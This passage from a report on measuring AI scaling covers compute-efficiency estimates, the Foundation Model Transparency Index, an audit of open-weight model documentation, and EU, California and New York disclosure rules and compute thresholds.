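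Part of this conflict may again come from training small models on very large amounts of text. That uses much more compute for each small gain in loss, so plotting results against total compute can hide real improvements in method. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues also included only open-weight models in these comparisons. Even so, a sixfold gain is better understood as an average over certain tests and models than as a rate that applies everywhere.

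### When the compute figures are missing or wrong

All these estimates need a compute figure for each model, and most proprietary developers don't publish one. An estimate that excludes their models describes open-weight developers rather than the whole field. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, as McCandlish believes, such an estimate also omits some of the strongest evidence of progress.

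Errors in outside estimates of compute carry over into estimates of efficiency gains. If an analyst finds a sixfold gain in compute efficiency over one year, but the compute estimate for the newer model is three times too high, the true gain is 18-fold. If the analyst instead finds a sixfold gain per year over three years, the same error means the true rate is 8.7-fold a year. If the estimates for the older and newer models are too high by the same factor, the errors cancel.

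Epoch AI's compute estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used for this purpose, because they already assume how efficient the model is. An analyst who used only 6ND would omit post-training compute, and so would wrongly attribute to efficiency everything DeepSeek-V3.2 gained over V3 from additional reinforcement learning.

Errors in compute estimates also affect how much of the improvement in scores is attributed to scale and how much to better methods. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and efficiency grows sixfold, the combined effect equals a 30-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods. Efficiency accounts for 53% of that on a logarithmic scale. If compute grew only about 4.2-fold a year, because outside estimates had drifted to three times too high by 2026, efficiency would have to grow 7.2-fold a year to produce the same scores, and its share would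 rise to 58%. Either way, the split is rough because the two growth rates come from different sets of models.

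## How much developers disclose, and what the law requires

Outsiders who measure scaling depend on figures that many developers don't publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tracked disclosure since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Most of that fall came from a change in which companies they scored, but several companies did become more secretive. New laws in the European Union, California and New York don't require developers to publish figures on model size and compute. Under the EU's rules, developers report them to regulators in confidence.

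### How the index works

The 2025 index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute; 30 cover the model itself and how the developer tested it; and 36 cover its use after release. One indicator, for example, requires a company to disclose how much compute it used in the final training run.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship model, covering every indicator, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers compiled reports from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two members of the team scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company then saw its draft scores and could correct them or release more information, which raised the scores by 9.7 points on average.

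Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, so a score partly measures how much effort a company put into the process. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part, so the average leaves out some companies that might have scored badly.

The average was 37 in 2023, when the index began. In 2025, scores ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM, the highest in the index's history. The table shows ten of the 13 companies and the share of points each earned in the three areas that matter most for measuring scale. "Model information" includes size and architecture, and "data properties" includes the amount of training data and its mix of languages and subjects.

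| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Compute | Data properties | Model information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 100% | 40% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 44% | 20% | 75% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 22% | 20% | 75% |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 11% | 20% | 75% |
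| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | – | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Wan and colleagues point out that developers disclose the least about compute for the models that outsiders estimate used the most. A trend based only on published figures would therefore miss many of the largest runs.

IBM and Writer were also the only companies to say what their models cost. IBM put the total for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run and $4 million for data processing. The rest went to post-training and to searching for good training settings. Writer spent $7 million to $8 million, about 80% of it on the final run by Wan and colleagues' reading. Because the final run took 20% of the total in one case and about 80% in the other, outsiders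 can't estimate a model's total cost by multiplying the cost of its final run by a standard factor.

Meta's transparency score roughly halved in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

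### Is the decline real?

The 17-point drop in the overall average between the 2024 and 2025 editions overstates how much individual companies' scores changed. The nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points on average, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average.

Even the smaller drop is between scores based on largely different indicators. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones, and wrote 55 new ones, often with a stricter standard. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for after pretraining.

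The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among the companies that stopped submitting reports. The model assessed for Mistral also changed, from one with downloadable weights to the proprietary Medium 3. The 37-point fall in Mistral's score therefore reflects a new product strategy, less cooperation and stricter indicators.

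Better evidence comes from companies that answered a question in 2024 and not in 2025:

- **AI21 Labs**, an Israeli developer, had disclosed 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. If the model saw each token once, the 6ND formula implies about 83 billion active parameters. For its 2025 model, AI21 gave neither figure.
- **OpenAI** had named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing. In 2025 it named nobody.
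- **Meta** had given both the type and number of its chips, 16,000 A100s. For Llama 4 it gave the type and a total of 7.38 million H100-hours, but not the number.

The companies stopped giving equivalent figures for newer models, which is enough to break a trend line, though they didn't retract the old ones. Meta is a weaker example of this than the other two, because chip-hours are more useful for estimating compute than a count of chips. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, 7.38 million chip-hours would amount to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

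### Forty-one releases compared

Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing indicators by applying one fixed set to old and new models. In their October 2026 audit, they scored 41 releases from 17 families, all with downloadable weights, on the 24 indicators from the 2025 index that concern pretraining. The 14 fully open releases averaged 16.1 out of 24. The other 27 averaged 5.2, and the best of them scored 10, below the worst fully open release. Part of that gap follows from the definition of "fully open", since a model must release its code and data to qualify, and releasing them also earns points.

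The table shows how scores changed within six families.

| Family | Scores out of 24, from the oldest release to the newest |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | LLM 6, MoE 6, V2 6, V3 5, V3.2 4, V4-Flash 3 |
| Gemma | Gemma 1 5, Gemma 2 5, Gemma 3 4 |
| Llama | Llama 1 10, Llama 2 6, Llama 3.1 8 |
| OLMo | OLMo 1 15, OLMo 2 17, OLMo 3 17 |
| Phi | Phi-1.5 5, Phi-3 9, Phi-4 7, Phi-4-mini 3 |
| Qwen | Qwen 5, Qwen2 3, Qwen2.5 3, Qwen3 5 |

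Islam and Zaman compared 24 releases from ten model families with their predecessors. The disclosure score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because 17 changes would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. It is much stronger evidence that disclosure doesn't reliably improve as developers gain experience.

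Two releases can also have the same total but disclose different things. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17. With OLMo 3, the Allen Institute gained three points for describing its web crawling, the subject mix of its data and its hardware. It lost three on disclosure of the compute used in the final run, the provider of that compute and the other models that OLMo 3 depends on.

Developers disclosed the amount of training data for 37 of the 41 releases. Only two releases met the requirement on compute for the final run, and none met the requirement on train-test overlap.

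These counts are low partly because the criteria are strict and give no credit for partial reporting. Some developers gave GPU-hours but didn't explain clearly enough how they had measured them or which stage of training the figures covered. Meta reported overlap figures for Llama 3.1 but received no point, since a developer had to cover all the relevant tests. The Apertus team reported the number of languages and the share of non-English text but received no credit for language composition. Readers can estimate compute more often than the audit's score suggests, because a token count is usually enough when the weights are public.

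The audit has other limits. Islam and Zaman normally included only models with a technical report, which favors well-documented ones. They assessed the documents available in 2026, so older models had had more time to accumulate them. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring. Both authors then checked every score, but the second checker could see the existing decisions and may have been influenced by them. A developer can also lose a point because its newer documents don't meet a requirement, even if its practice hasn't changed. To address this, Islam and Zaman suggest that each report list which earlier descriptions still apply.

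### Downloadable weights are not documentation

A developer can release a model's weights without explaining how it made them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, average 30 on the transparency index, below the overall average of 41. IBM and AI21 Labs also release weights and average 81. Writer, which doesn't offer its flagship model for download, scored 72.

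Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

Still, these three companies disclose more about scaling than their total scores suggest. All three disclosed the size of their training data, and each earned 75% of the points for model information, while Google and OpenAI earned none. They lost many of their points in areas such as usage statistics and monitoring after release. DeepSeek ranked third of the 13 companies on compute. A researcher who wants to know how much larger models have become will learn more from DeepSeek than from Anthropic, even though Anthropic's total score was 14 points higher.

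### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file on each one. Under *Article 53*, they must give it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. *Annex XI* (2024) requires the file to cover the sources and amount of training data, the compute in FLOP, the training time, the energy used and the results of the developer's tests. For models classed as posing systemic risk, the file must also describe in detail how the developer evaluated them.

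The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, includes a form that sets out how precise each figure must be and who may see it.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
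| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and days of chip time | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The AI Office could use these figures to check a developer's compute in two ways, by calculating it from parameters and tokens or from chip time. Outsiders can do the same for DeepSeek-V3. But the form covers total parameters, not active ones, so for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, the office would need to find the active count in the description of the model's design or request it separately.

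The AI Office can't collect all this routinely. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and ask only for what it strictly needs. Officials must keep the answers confidential. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information, but doesn't require it.

Every developer must also give the public a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. This applies even to open-source models, which are exempt from the technical file unless they pose systemic risk. Wan and colleagues expect these summaries to raise future scores on training data, the weakest area in all three editions of the index. They know the rules well, since Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was vice-chair of the group that wrote the code's transparency chapter.

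It is early to judge the effect. The AI Office could begin enforcing the rules for new models in August 2026, and can do so for existing ones from August 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, but if they offer models in the EU, they must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

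### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws focus on catastrophic risk. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose whether outsiders took part. They must publish a safety framework as well. ZwillGen's list does not include parameters, training tokens, compute or ordinary benchmark scores.

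PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that large developers must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries go only to the state. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions.

A different California law covers training data. Since January 2026, it has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI, according to the summary at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The law applies to any generative AI system offered to Californians, whatever its size.

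New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires much the same transparency report as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that in both states an ordinary system card or model card meets the requirement if it includes the necessary items. Most leading developers already publish such cards, so the law may do little to change what outsiders can read. New York also exempts reports of safety incidents and internal risks from its public records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028, a state office will publish an annual report that combines and anonymizes information about incidents.

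The state laws could still provide indirect evidence about compute. A developer that describes a release as a frontier model under either law is in effect stating that training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Publishing a card doesn't imply the same, because a developer may voluntarily publish one for a smaller model.

### Do compute thresholds catch the right models?

Legislators chose compute because a developer can calculate it before releasing a model, and largely before training it. Nobody has to agree on a benchmark, and small companies can easily tell that the law doesn't apply to them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York's original bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose compute also cost more than $100 million. A run of that size would cost about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour and typical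 speeds, so a 30% fall in the price of computing would have put it below the cost threshold.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers can achieve more capability with the same compute every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A model with that ability could then fall below both the American threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Efficiency may improve more slowly for many abilities, which would delay the problem but not prevent it.

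Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If so, the duty to publish a transparency report doesn't apply to those models, and Anthropic publishes their system cards by choice. It may still have duties as a company, such as publishing a safety framework, because these depend on whether it has trained any model above that threshold.

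DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and adding post-training could well put it above. The method of counting could therefore determine whether a free and open-source release of the model would be exempt from the technical file requirement.

*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation. A lower compute threshold would cover more of these models, but also many harmless ones. A threshold based on capability scores would be more directly tied to the risk, though a developer could influence the scores through its choice of tests, prompts and training material. Compute works reasonably well as a first filter if legislators are willing to revise the threshold and regulators can also examine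 models below it.

### The case for secrecy

Google gave Wan and colleagues the most detailed defense of withholding information. It argued that exact FLOP and parameter counts, combined with a description of the architecture and training data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach." It added that someone with bad intentions could use the same details to reverse-engineer a model and find weaknesses, and that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful text in them. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered more briefly that the information is proprietary.

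The argument about combining figures is a good one, since two numbers from AI21 were enough to estimate the size of its model. IBM's score of 95 shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, but a frontier developer could still be harmed by disclosing that much. IBM's flagship is a small model sold to businesses that value documentation, so IBM risks less by being open and benefits more.

Security is a more persuasive reason to withhold data sources than to withhold a single compute total. Companies also disclose some security information. Anthropic and Google both told the index's researchers how they protect their models' weights from theft, in detail that Wan and colleagues consider safe to publish.

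Confidential reporting to the AI Office addresses most of the concern about competition, since rivals never see the figures, but it doesn't help researchers who want to check a published trend. Publishing rounded or delayed figures would help them with less competitive harm to developers. Giving compute to the nearest order of magnitude would reveal little about a model's design, and GPT-4's parameter count can hardly be of much use to a competitor more than three years after its release.
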